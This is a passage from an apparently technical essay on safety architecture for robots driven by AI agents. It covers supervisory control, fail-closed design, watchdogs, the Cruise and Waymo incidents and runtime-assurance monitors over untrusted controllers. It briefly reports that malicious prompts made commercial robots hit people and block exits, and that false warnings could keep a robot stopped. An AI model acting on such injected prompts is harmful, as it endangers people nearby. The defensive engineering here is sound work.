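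Frequent checks reduce the problem but can't remove it, because the robot still needs 0.45 metres to brake even with no delay. A rule for a moving machine must therefore cover where the machine will be when it stops and who might be there by then, as well as its present state. If the layer checks all this continuously and can also stop the robot, it does much more than approve commands.

### Some hazards begin without a command

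A layer that checks only commands cannot stop a hazard that arises when there is no new command to reject. For example, a parked robot may roll down a ramp when its brake slips. More often, someone walks into a robot's path after a harmless command has been approved.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives a precise account of this limit. It treats a plant, such as a factory line, as a source of events. A program called the supervisor watches these events and can disable some of them, such as "start driving". It cannot disable others, which are called uncontrollable. The paper's examples of these include machine breakdowns, lost network packets and outside disturbances. A person stepping forward is also an uncontrollable event.

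Write $L$ for the set of all event sequences that are physically possible, $K$ for the acceptable ones, $\overline{K}$ for every opening part of an acceptable sequence, and $\Sigma_u$ for the uncontrollable events. $K$ is controllable if

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}$$

Any acceptable history must remain acceptable after any uncontrollable event that could physically come next. If $K$ contains every prefix of its sequences, a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly $K$ only when this condition is true.

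Suppose the warehouse's rule is that nobody steps in front of a moving robot. The sequence "the robot starts driving" is acceptable, but a person can then step out and make the sequence unacceptable, so the condition fails. A supervisor that can only permit or deny the robot's commands cannot guarantee this rule, whatever software it runs.

The supervisor could, however, intervene earlier to avoid situations in which an uncontrollable event would do harm. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's, and it must keep the animals out of the same room while always leaving them a way back to where they started. It lets only one animal out at a time and keeps the other shut in its own room, so the door it cannot close never lets the cat reach the mouse. Ramadge and Wonham note that the animals could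 represent autonomous vehicles in a factory.

They also prove that a largest controllable part of $K$ always exists, though it may be empty. This part gives the supervisor as much freedom as the rule allows. In a warehouse where people can step out from behind any rack at any time, it contains only the sequences in which the robot stands still. The maze has a better solution because its supervisor can confine the mouse, whereas a warehouse's policy layer cannot confine the staff.

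No rule about commands can make a person's movement controllable, so engineers get around this limit by changing the building or the machine. A fence makes it physically impossible for a person to step out. A locking bolt on a guard door lets the safety controller keep the door shut.

The theory is stricter than engineering practice because it doesn't account for probabilities or degrees of harm. A light robot moving at 0.2 metres per second might bump into somebody without hurting them, so a designer could reasonably include that contact in $K$, which would make more of the robot's useful work controllable. The limit still applies to machines heavy or fast enough to injure people.

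So far, we have assumed that the supervisor receives a report of every event, but a real supervisor misses some. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the stricter standard for that case, requiring $K$ to be observable as well as controllable. Roughly, this means that when two histories produce the same readings, the same decision must be right for both. For example, an empty aisle and an aisle with somebody crouching behind a pallet can produce identical scanner readings. The supervisor must then make the same decision in both situations, and it will be wrong in one of them.

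### Missing, late and interrupted commands

Failing to send a command can also be dangerous. The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment, and it lists failure to act as one of four kinds. The second column of the table gives the handbook's aircraft examples, and the last two columns apply the same idea to the warehouse robot.

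| Kind | Automatic aircraft brakes | Warehouse robot | Can denying a command help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller gives no command | No braking after landing | Nothing tells the robot to slow for a blind corner | No, there is no command to deny |
| The controller gives a harmful command | Braking during a normal take-off | The agent sends the robot into an occupied aisle | Yes |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown | The gripper opens before the box is on the shelf | Yes if it is early, no if it is late |
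| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | Braking ends before the aircraft is slow enough | The robot releases its brake while still on a ramp | Only if the layer can interrupt a motion or extend it |

The handbook describes the four kinds as provably complete. This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. A gate that can only permit or deny commands is well suited to just one of the four kinds.

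Denying a command can even create a hazard. For example, a drone has a rule against landing outside its depot. Its battery starts to fail over an empty field, and the agent asks to land there. The gate correctly applies the rule and denies the request, so the drone never receives the landing command it needs and stays in the air until it falls.

The *STPA Handbook* also says that nobody can judge a command without its context. Engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were always unsafe. Every command on an allowlist like ROSClaw's is there because it is safe in some situations, so being on the list doesn't show that it is safe now. The handbook tells analysts to describe the context using the machine's true state rather than the controller's estimate of it, but an approval can only use the estimate.

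A policy layer can do more than allow or block commands. A monitor that can insert steps, like those of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, could add the missing command to slow down at the corner. But it has to do so at the right moment, which depends on the robot's position, speed and braking, even when the agent has sent nothing for minutes. The monitor is then controlling the robot, and its own timing errors could also injure someone.

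### Permitted commands can add up to a hazard

Two commands may each be safe alone and dangerous together. Take a narrow robot whose wheels are 0.3 metres apart and which can raise a shelf of goods. It follows ROSClaw's limits of 1.0 metre per second forward and 1.5 radians per second of turning. At both limits together, the sideways acceleration is $v\omega = 1.5$ metres per second squared. For wheels a distance $b$ apart and a centre of gravity at height $h$, the robot starts to tip at about:

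$$a_{\text{tip}} = \frac{g\,b}{2h}$$

With the shelf down, the centre of gravity is at 0.4 metres and the robot tips at a sideways acceleration of 3.7 metres per second squared, so the turn is safe. Raising the shelf is also safe while the robot stands still. But if the raised shelf lifts the centre of gravity to 1.1 metres, the tipping threshold drops to 1.3 metres per second squared, and the robot can tip over in a turn that satisfies both speed limits. These dimensions are invented. Forklift drivers learn to lower their loads before turning because a raised load makes a truck easier to tip in the same way.

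Each added robot multiplies the number of joint states. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of two independent users of one shared resource, which could be two robots and a narrow crossing. Each user is idle, waiting or using the resource, so the pair has $3 \times 3 = 9$ joint states. In one of these, both robots are in the crossing, although neither broke a rule about its own behaviour by entering. Ten such robots have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint states.

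Policy layers can track sequences to some extent. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's monitor has rules that cover both a robot's base and its arm, and AuthGuard-R may permit an action before a pickup and forbid it afterwards. But Chepuri and Srivastava define a safe sequence as one in which every action passes the safety check in its own state. That check catches the raised shelf only if the state records the shelf's height and someone has written a rule linking height to turning speed. Designers are likely to foresee this case, but with thousands of joint states they will probably miss others.

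Adding more checks can create new problems. Ramadge and Wonham prove that two supervisors that each allow a plant to finish its work can bring it to a standstill when they operate together. For example, one rule might forbid a robot from stopping on a railway crossing in the yard, while another forbids it from entering an occupied loading bay. If the robot is on the crossing and the bay ahead is occupied, it can neither go forward nor stop without breaking a rule, and stopping is its most dangerous option.

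### Brakes, drives and links can fail after approval

A machine may fail to carry out an approved command even when the command is correct. The *STPA Handbook* treats such failures as a separate source of hazards. In its examples, the brake controller sends the right command but the actuator breaks, a wiring error keeps the command from arriving, a leak lowers the hydraulic pressure, or the wheels slide on a wet runway. A faulty valve can also apply the brakes during take-off without any command.

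A lost link alone can make an approved command unsafe on the warehouse robot. If the stop order arrives one second later than usual, the robot travels another 1.2 metres, more than the entire 0.95 metres that the stopping-distance rule allowed.

A failed command can also make later approvals unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* warns that control software often assumes its previous commands worked, particularly when it gets no feedback. A policy layer that approved "close the gripper" may record the gripper as closed and then approve a lift. If the gripper jammed half open, the policy layer approved the lift based on a false record.

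A broken brake can make an approved command unsafe, even if the fault is a maintenance problem that the policy layer didn't cause. The people who rely on the layer's approval want to know whether the robot will hurt somebody, and that depends on the brakes as much as on the command. Testing the brakes before each trip, and keeping the robot parked if they are weak, catches existing faults but can't catch a hose that bursts two minutes later. In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, such a breakdown is another uncontrollable event.

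Safety controllers can be affected by the same broken parts, but their designers calculate a rate of dangerous failure for the whole path from sensor to motor. The policy layer's approval has no such rate, because its check ends before the hardware acts.

### A policy layer that controls the brakes

All six problems seem solvable by a policy layer that has live sensors, an accurate model of the machine's motion and direct control of the brakes, and that monitors every movement from start to finish. It could then detect the person who steps out, allow for the raised shelf and stop the machine when a stop command is missing.

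This works in theory. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) studies supervisors that can force some events as well as disable others. A forced event happens before any other event can, including an uncontrollable one. In one example, the supervisor can force an aircraft to land but cannot keep it in the air indefinitely.

A supervisor that can force events can succeed under a weaker condition than ordinary controllability. After every acceptable sequence of events, either no uncontrollable event can make the sequence unacceptable, or the supervisor can force an event that keeps it acceptable and occurs before any event the supervisor cannot force. If the supervisor cannot force any events, this is the ordinary controllability condition. A supervisor that can force the robot to stop may therefore guarantee rules that a gate that only permits or denies commands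 cannot.

However, the mathematics leaves out time, so forced events take effect immediately in the model. In the warehouse example, a real stop takes one second from sensor reading to standstill, so forcing it helps only if the approaching person is still at least 2.45 metres away. Other methods, such as barrier functions, include the machine's dynamics in the condition.

A layer that can do these things has the sensor, logic and actuator of a safety function. If people depend on it to avoid injury, it has to meet the standard for safety functions, even if its makers call it something else.

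Ordinary software would struggle to do so. Suppose the program hangs once a year while the robot is moving, a respectable record for a program on a general-purpose computer. One dangerous failure in 8,760 hours is a rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ per hour, too high even for PL a, the lowest performance level. A separate watchdog that detected 99% of the hangs and cut the motor power would reduce the rate to $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which meets PL c but is slightly too high for PL d. The failure rates of the sensors, the brakes and any learned model in the chain add to this, and a model's rate is much harder to establish.

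A smart layer with good cameras might prevent more injuries than a certified scanner that cannot recognise objects. For example, a scanner near floor level can miss an arm reaching down from above, which a camera system could catch. A developer could add such a layer to reduce risk further. But removing the scanner requires evidence of how often the layer fails, which its record of approvals doesn't provide.

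A builder could split the enforcement layer in two. A small safety controller with its own hardware would measure distance and stop the motors, while ordinary software would check missions and destinations. The reply is then correct about what a machine needs, but it no longer supports the idea that approval alone is enough.

### Interlocks depend on estimates too

Safety controllers cannot directly detect whether someone is in danger either. They rely on a signal from a switch or a scanner to indicate that nobody is, and that indication can be wrong even when every component is working.

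Thomas (2018) describes how safety logic delayed braking on Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw in September 1993. Because some braking systems are dangerous in flight, the logic held them all back until it had signs that the aircraft was on the ground. It checked for 6.3 tons of weight on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway without spinning up. The wheel brakes took 4 seconds to engage and the reverse thrusters took 9, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

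The accident followed the same pattern as the failures of policy layers. An estimate satisfied a rule but did not match reality, so no command to brake was issued. Satisfying an interlock's conditions therefore doesn't prove that an action is safe, for the same reason that approval by a policy layer doesn't.

Interlocks still differ from command approvals in some ways. A typical interlock relies on a simple estimate, which may be a single switch position or measured distance, so engineers can list the ways it could be wrong and test them. That isn't practical for a map that a learned model has assembled from camera images. The interlock also keeps measuring while the machine moves. If the door opens two seconds after the arm starts, the controller responds, but the earlier approval doesn't change.

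A safety controller's ability to force a stop also matters. Neither the controller nor a policy layer can prevent a person from stepping through a light curtain, but the controller can remove torque from the motors without waiting for a command, and the curtain is far enough from the arm that the arm can stop before the person reaches it. Redundancy and diagnostics deal with many of the hardware failures that can occur after a command is approved.

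Warsaw shows the limits of these advantages. Better switches would not have prevented the accident, because the designers had chosen the wrong conditions. Withholding an action was also dangerous in this case, since an aircraft on a short stretch of wet runway needs its brakes at once. A robot arm in a fenced cell, by contrast, is usually safe when its interlock blocks motion by mistake.

### Authorized, safe, both or neither

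Authorization and safety are separate, and an approval doesn't necessarily establish either. For instance, ROSClaw's validator may approve a trip that nobody authorized. If the rules encode a signed mission, an approval is good evidence that an action is authorized but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Robots have also taken actions that were both unauthorized and unsafe. Ravichandran and colleagues note that earlier researchers used malicious prompts to make commercial robots collide with people and block emergency exits.

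| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** | A hospital robot takes a medicine package to Station 101, as the operator asked, along a clear corridor | A warehouse robot heads for the pallet its operator chose at 1.2 metres per second, with only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor ahead |
| **Not authorized** | The hospital robot follows a misleading printed notice and takes the package to Station 103, driving slowly and keeping clear of people | An attacker's prompt makes a robot drive into a person |

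## Failing closed, failing safe and continuing to operate

A policy layer can approve or deny commands only while it is running. Servers crash, networks lose messages and power fails, so designers have to decide in advance what the machine will do when it receives no decision from the layer.

### Four responses to a failure

A component fails closed if its failure causes commands to be denied. Suppose the server running the warehouse robot's policy layer crashes. The enforcement point on the robot requests a decision, gets no reply and blocks the command. If the policy layer failed open instead, the enforcement point would let every command through, and an attacker could bypass the whole policy by crashing the server.

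A component fails safe if its failure moves the machine to a safe state or keeps it there. Many robot arms, for example, have spring-applied brakes on their joints. A spring pushes each brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while current flows. If the power fails, the spring closes the brake and stops the joint.

A fail-secure device still keeps intruders out when it fails, as an electronic door lock does if it stays locked during a power cut. Such a lock could trap people in a fire, so locks on escape routes usually release when they lose power. If the bolt on a robot cell's guard door stays locked when the power fails, nobody can walk up to an arm that is still coasting, but a technician already inside needs a handle that opens the door.

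A system is fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so its electronic flight controls have to survive the loss of a computer. In a simple arrangement, three computers calculate the same output and the system ignores any one that disagrees with the other two. After one computer fails, a disagreement between the remaining two can reveal a second failure, but not which computer is right. If the aircraft has to survive a second failure too, designers add more computers or a different kind of backup.

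A system fails safe when the machine ends up in a safe physical state. Failing closed only denies permission, so a robot can keep moving even after its policy server has failed closed as designed.

### What a denied command leaves in place

If the server crashes while the warehouse robot is driving towards pallet 7, the enforcement point refuses every new command from the agent, even "stop". Nav2 already has its goal, so it keeps driving the robot there. If the agent had set the speed directly, the motion controller might still hold the last value. Many wheel controllers discard a speed command after about half a second without a new one, but the builder has to confirm that this one does.

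Refusing commands does not remove energy from the machine either. A moving mass $m$ at speed $v$ and a mass $M$ raised to height $h$ together hold

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + Mgh$$

Switching off a machine's power can leave energy stored in it. A 300-kilogram robot moving at 1.2 metres per second has about 216 joules of kinetic energy. If it is also holding a 200-kilogram shelf one metre up, the shelf adds about 1,960 joules of potential energy, nine times as much. A 2,000-kilogram car moving at 30 metres per second has 900,000 joules of kinetic energy. Brakes have to absorb the kinetic energy, and something has to hold the shelf up or lower it. Compressed air can also remain in a gripper, and charge can remain in a motor drive's capacitors.

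### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

A robot can detect that its commanding software has stopped working if that software has to report regularly. Each report is called a heartbeat, and the device that waits for it is a watchdog timer. They work together as follows:

1. The control program reads its sensors, calculates a command and sends a heartbeat, for example every 0.1 seconds.
2. The watchdog, which has its own clock, counts down from a set time called the timeout. Each heartbeat returns it to the full value.
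3. If the program crashes or the connection drops, the heartbeats cease and the count reaches zero.
4. The watchdog then starts the protective response itself, such as braking the motors and removing their power.

The heartbeat should come from the same loop that controls the robot. If another part of the program sends it, the watchdog may keep receiving heartbeats after the control loop has frozen. Some watchdogs also treat early heartbeats as a fault, because a program stuck in a short loop can send them very quickly. Even a correct heartbeat shows only that the program is running, so the watchdog can't use it to detect that an agent is driving to the wrong pallet.

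The timeout depends on how far the machine can safely travel before the watchdog responds. Let $D$ be the distance the robot can rely on being clear and $d_{\text{stop}}$ the distance it needs for reaction, braking and a margin. The timeout $T$ must satisfy

$$vT + d_{\text{stop}} \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \frac{D - d_{\text{stop}}}{v}$$

The warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second. If it can rely on 1.5 metres of clear space, the timeout can be at most $(1.5 - 0.95)/1.2 \approx 0.46$ seconds.

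A much shorter timeout would stop the robot needlessly whenever a few heartbeats were lost. The table assumes ten heartbeats a second, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost.

| Timeout (s) | Distance covered before it expires (m) | Missed heartbeats that trigger a stop | Approximate rate of false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 1 | 360 an hour |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 in a row | 4 an hour |
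| 0.35 | 0.42 | 3 in a row | 1 in 28 hours |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 4 in a row | 1 in 2,800 hours |

Here 0.45 seconds meets both requirements. Real radio links lose messages in bursts, for instance when the robot passes behind a metal rack, so the last row is optimistic. A wired connection on the robot loses far fewer messages and permits a shorter timeout. Slowing the robot to 0.6 metres per second reduces its stopping distance to 0.46 metres and raises the longest acceptable timeout to about 1.7 seconds.

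### Approvals that lapse

An approval can work much like a heartbeat. The policy server grants permission for a limited period, and the robot has to renew it before the period ends. If the server crashes, the permission expires without anyone sending a message. In a system that relies on a cancellation message, the robot continues if the message never arrives. One robot may need two approval periods, a long one for the operator's mission and a much shorter one for its current speed and direction.

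When an approval lapses, the robot needs a defined response that runs without the policy server. Chepuri and Srivastava let a robot act only if both the authorization gate and the safety gate accept the action. If a builder applied that rule to braking, an expired mission would prevent the robot from braking. A design with two gates therefore needs a small set of preauthorized emergency actions. Depending on the machine, these might include braking, lowering a load or landing.

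The safety controller should be able to start emergency actions by itself. A policy server can also request a stop, but it should not be able to veto one. The designer has to check each emergency action in the situations where the robot might use it. For example, braking is the wrong response on a railway crossing.

Attackers can also exploit emergency actions. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that somebody could keep a robot stopped by repeatedly feeding it false warnings. If text on a printed sign could trigger the emergency stop, the attack would take almost no effort. The emergency stop should therefore depend on physical buttons and trusted sensors.

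### When authority ends in the middle of an action

In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that physical actions are not atomic. In computing, an atomic operation happens completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails halfway, the bank's software can undo it, leaving both accounts unchanged. A robot that has pushed a pallet halfway onto a rack can't undo the action without moving again, and stopping there may leave the pallet unstable.

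Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard. If a person walks up to the robot, it must stop dangerous motion at once. If its lifting motor fails, it may be unable to end the task in an orderly way. But if the operator cancels the job, the robot still works and nobody is in danger, so it usually has time to finish placing the pallet or take it back. Triggering the same emergency stop in all three cases creates an unnecessary hazard whenever a mission expires at a point where stopping abruptly is unsafe.

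Finishing a pallet placement may be safe, but it is unauthorized if the operator's permission has ended. When approving a mission, the operator should therefore also approve how the agent may end it, for example "if I cancel after the pallet touches the rack, finish placing it, then stop". This permission has to be narrow, or an agent could treat the rest of a long job as part of ending the mission.

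Factories may already have suitable exits. Gill-Lakhowal lists safety functions, the positions that equipment takes when it fails, and PackML and ISA-88, two industrial standards that describe the states of machines and batch processes, and recommends checking what these cover. That seems especially important with an agent, because an exit written for a fixed sequence of movements may not suit a sequence that the agent has just composed.

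The article also recommends withdrawing authorization at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit plan. If stopping is dangerous during 2% of an action, $n$ random withdrawals all miss that period with probability $0.98^n$, so testers need 149 trials for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. They should also test moments they already suspect are dangerous, such as when the pallet first touches the rack. Gill-Lakhowal wants the records to show how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit and what authority existed throughout the action.

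### Four machines that need time to become safe

A machine that isn't safe when its power goes off has to keep some equipment running until it reaches a safe state. The times below are illustrative.

| Machine | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 60 metres up | On the ground away from people, with its rotors off | 20 seconds straight down, or 80 seconds via a site 600 metres away | Battery, rotors, flight controller, position estimate and a check of the landing area |
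| Car at 108 km/h on a motorway | Stopped clear of the traffic lanes | 30 seconds or more, against 10 seconds to stop in its lane | Power, brakes, steering and detection of surrounding traffic |
| Arm holding a load | Load resting on a surface, or held by brakes and a closed gripper | Several seconds to put the load down, or 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to apply the brakes | Brakes and gripper, plus motors and control to put the load down |
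| Two-legged robot | Sitting or kneeling, with its motors off | About 3 seconds | Battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balance controller |

If a drone's motors stopped 60 metres up, it would hit the ground after about 3.5 seconds at 34 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A drone that loses approval should therefore begin landing. It needs advance permission to fly the route to its landing site, and enough battery to get there. If it has also lost its position estimate, it may have to descend where it is, which makes checking the landing area more important.

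The car can brake to a halt in its lane in 10 seconds and 150 metres. A driver behind it at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop. The driver may not see the stationary car that far ahead in fog or around a bend. Reaching the hard shoulder is better, but to get there the car has to keep steering and detecting traffic for another 20 seconds or so.

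How well a car can do this depends on what has failed. Cruise (2024), a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, described five degraded states in material it filed with a California regulator. In the first, the car can work until the end of the day; in the second, it returns to the depot; and in the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, the car has partly lost its main driving system, so it switches to a secondary system, slows gradually and steers away from places such as intersections. In the fifth, it has lost the main system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

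The backup needs to work only until the car has stopped. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours and stopping takes 30 seconds, the chance that it fails during the stop is about 1 in 1.2 million. This assumes that the backup was working at the start and that whatever disabled the main system did not damage it too.

The arm's drive should keep holding the load until the brake has closed. If the drive removes torque 0.1 seconds before the brake closes, an unsupported load can fall about 5 centimetres, and in 0.2 seconds it can fall about 20. A vacuum gripper can also drop the load when its pump stops, whereas a gripper that a spring holds closed keeps its grip. If the arm has pinned somebody's hand, a locked joint isn't safe, so people need a way to release it without waiting for the agent.

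A standing robot without power tips over like a pencil on its point. With its centre of gravity at height $h$ above its feet, a small initial lean $\theta_0$ grows to $\theta$ in roughly

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}\;\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(\frac{\theta}{\theta_0}\right)$$

For a height of one metre, the lean grows from 2 to 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves a person nearby little time to move. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because a real robot would fold at the knees. An emergency stop for such a robot might make it sit down before removing power, but the balance controller then becomes part of the safety function. If the balance controller has failed, only distance protects the people around the robot.

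### The Cruise collision

A driverless car may manoeuvre to a stop that its makers call a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the term refers to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to a minimum. A pedestrian in San Francisco suffered severe injuries after a Cruise car moved to reach such a condition.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 kilometres per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About one-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her roughly 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour, before its final stop.

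Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, investigated the second movement. Its analysis, included in Cruise's filing, attributes the movement to the software's wrong conclusion about where the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the laser sensors involved had only her raised leg in view. The software recorded her position incorrectly, so it classified a frontal collision as a side collision. Instead of an emergency stop, it then selected a milder response, stopping at the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the software did not accept the location because of an error in its map.

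Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed. Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have changed which response the software chose, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. The software needed the pedestrian's location to choose a different response.

The dragging ended because one wheel rotated out of step with the others. The car's monitoring software registered a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car came to rest three seconds later, and the software had still not detected a person underneath. Koopman reports that the car might have continued for up to 30 metres if the wheels had stayed in step.

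Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. In this case, staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over and their video was slightly delayed. A wait of perhaps ten seconds might have been enough for staff to tell it to stay put. He suggests that public criticism of earlier cars that stopped and blocked traffic could have encouraged the quick pull-over, though he has no direct evidence of this.

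Cruise commissioned the investigations, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. The car was in a safer state during its first, very brief stop than at any point in the manoeuvre that followed.

### The San Francisco power outage

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city added to congestion by waiting for help. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before crossing. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog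 that left cars waiting for answers. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

Asking for confirmation is a way of failing closed, since the car waits when it cannot decide by itself. According to Waymo, this worked during smaller outages. It could fail suddenly in a larger one because a queue builds up once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose that 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one faces a delay of 7.5 minutes. These numbers are invented, but The Voice of San Francisco reported a similar pattern, in which the cars managed the early part of the blackout and then overloaded the remote staff in the evening.

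The number of stranded cars is uncertain. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the local fleet at about 1,000, but Local News Matters reports that over 1,500 vehicles became inoperable. The larger figure may count repeated stoppages. According to Stanford CIS, some robotaxis blocked others. Workers may therefore have to free the blocking cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

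The delays affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, though the city says its records are incomplete. A Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

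Koopman said this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That seems mostly right, although the confirmation rule was a design decision. Waymo says it adopted the rule during early deployment and is now changing it to suit a larger fleet.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now notify all its cars of a regional outage, so that they need not request help at dark signals. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a human check and depends on the message reaching the cars. Axios reported that the outage had disrupted mobile networks too. A car that receives no message still needs a sensible default, and somebody has to be available to move it if it stops. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the city and Waymo agree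 that first responders too often have to move stopped cars.

### When stopping is the greater danger

The outage supports the serious objection that failing closed can also injure people if it causes frequent stops. A stopped car can cause a crash or block an ambulance, and workers may disable a safety device that keeps interrupting them.

Designers can weigh this with a simple comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is real, $C$ the expected harm if the machine continues into a real hazard, and $S$ the expected harm from stopping. Stopping is better when

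$$pC > S, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S}{C}$$

Stopping a robot arm in a fenced cell usually does almost no harm ($S$ is close to zero), so the arm should stop at the slightest doubt. If stopping a car on a motorway does one-fiftieth as much expected harm as driving into a real hazard, the car should stop when the probability of a real hazard exceeds 2%. Below that, it can slow down or move towards the shoulder. Slowing down does less harm than stopping, and it shortens the distance the car will need to stop if the hazard is real.

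The value of $S$ also depends on what other machines are doing. One stopped taxi delays a few drivers, but the three-hundredth might block the last clear route for a fire engine. A rule that works well for each car can therefore be wrong for the fleet. This is a good reason to change Waymo's confirmation rule, but not to move a car that has just hit something unidentified. There, $C$ includes crushing a person, and waiting ten seconds for a remote worker usually does little harm.

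Makers can also respond badly to false alarms, as Uber did when it delayed its test car's emergency braking. Better sensors, earlier slowing and more places to pull over would reduce unnecessary stops without delaying the necessary ones.

A company with 1,000 cars could also use a simulation of the city to test for the fleet problem before an outage occurs. It could withdraw approval from all the simulated cars at once, at randomly chosen times, and check whether a fire engine could still get through.

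## Monitors that override a controller before a limit is reached

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller's commands while the machine runs, and replaces or adjusts them before the machine passes a safety limit. Because the monitor predicts how the machine will move, it can slow the machine early, which often avoids an emergency stop. This prediction requires a model of the machine's motion, which neither ROSClaw's speed limits nor a door interlock contains.

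Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the monitor works the same way whether it supervises a person, conventional code or a neural network, and that engineers can update the controller without verifying the monitor again. This is attractive for learned controllers, which are too complex to verify by the usual methods. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

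### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and three colleagues presented it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running, and Sha made the general case for it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three main parts:

1. An untrusted controller does the useful work. It may be fast and capable, but nobody has shown that it is always safe.
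2. A trusted controller does something simple, such as braking in a straight line, and engineers can verify it thoroughly.
3. A switch normally passes on the untrusted controller's commands. It hands the machine to the trusted controller when a limit is at risk.

On the warehouse robot, the agent and its navigation software would be the untrusted part, and a braking routine would be the trusted part. The switch only has to check whether the braking routine could still stop the robot in time, not whether the agent chose a good route.

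### Why switching at the limit is too late

A machine can still be within its limits when it is already certain to exceed them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine within its limits. Write $A$ for the states within the limits and $\phi(u; x)$ for the state that the machine reaches if the trusted controller takes over in state $x$ and runs for a time $u$. The recoverable set is:

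$$R = \{x : \phi(u; x) \in A \ \text{for every } u \ge 0\}$$

The gap between a robot and a stationary obstacle ahead is recoverable if it is at least the distance the robot needs to react and brake. For the warehouse robot at 1.2 metres per second, this is 0.75 metres without the safety margin. If the switch is triggered only when the robot reaches a limit line on the floor, the robot stops 0.75 metres past the line.

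The switch also has to allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the gap is 0.80 metres. The robot can still recover, but by the next check it will have moved 12 centimetres, and the remaining 0.68 metres will be too short. Hobbs and colleagues describe switches that avoid this by calculating the state after the next command and accepting the command only if that state is recoverable.

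A more capable trusted controller enlarges the recoverable set, so the switch can intervene later. The trusted controller also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A ground robot can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft might fly in a circle known to be clear, and a spacecraft might enter an orbit that never crosses another spacecraft's path.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance for a simple machine. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the trusted controller from the predicted next state and check the resulting path. This is often easier, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the path gets longer.

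### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, which can make the machine jerk or alternate rapidly between controllers. A safety filter instead changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, written $h(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

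$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{desired}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

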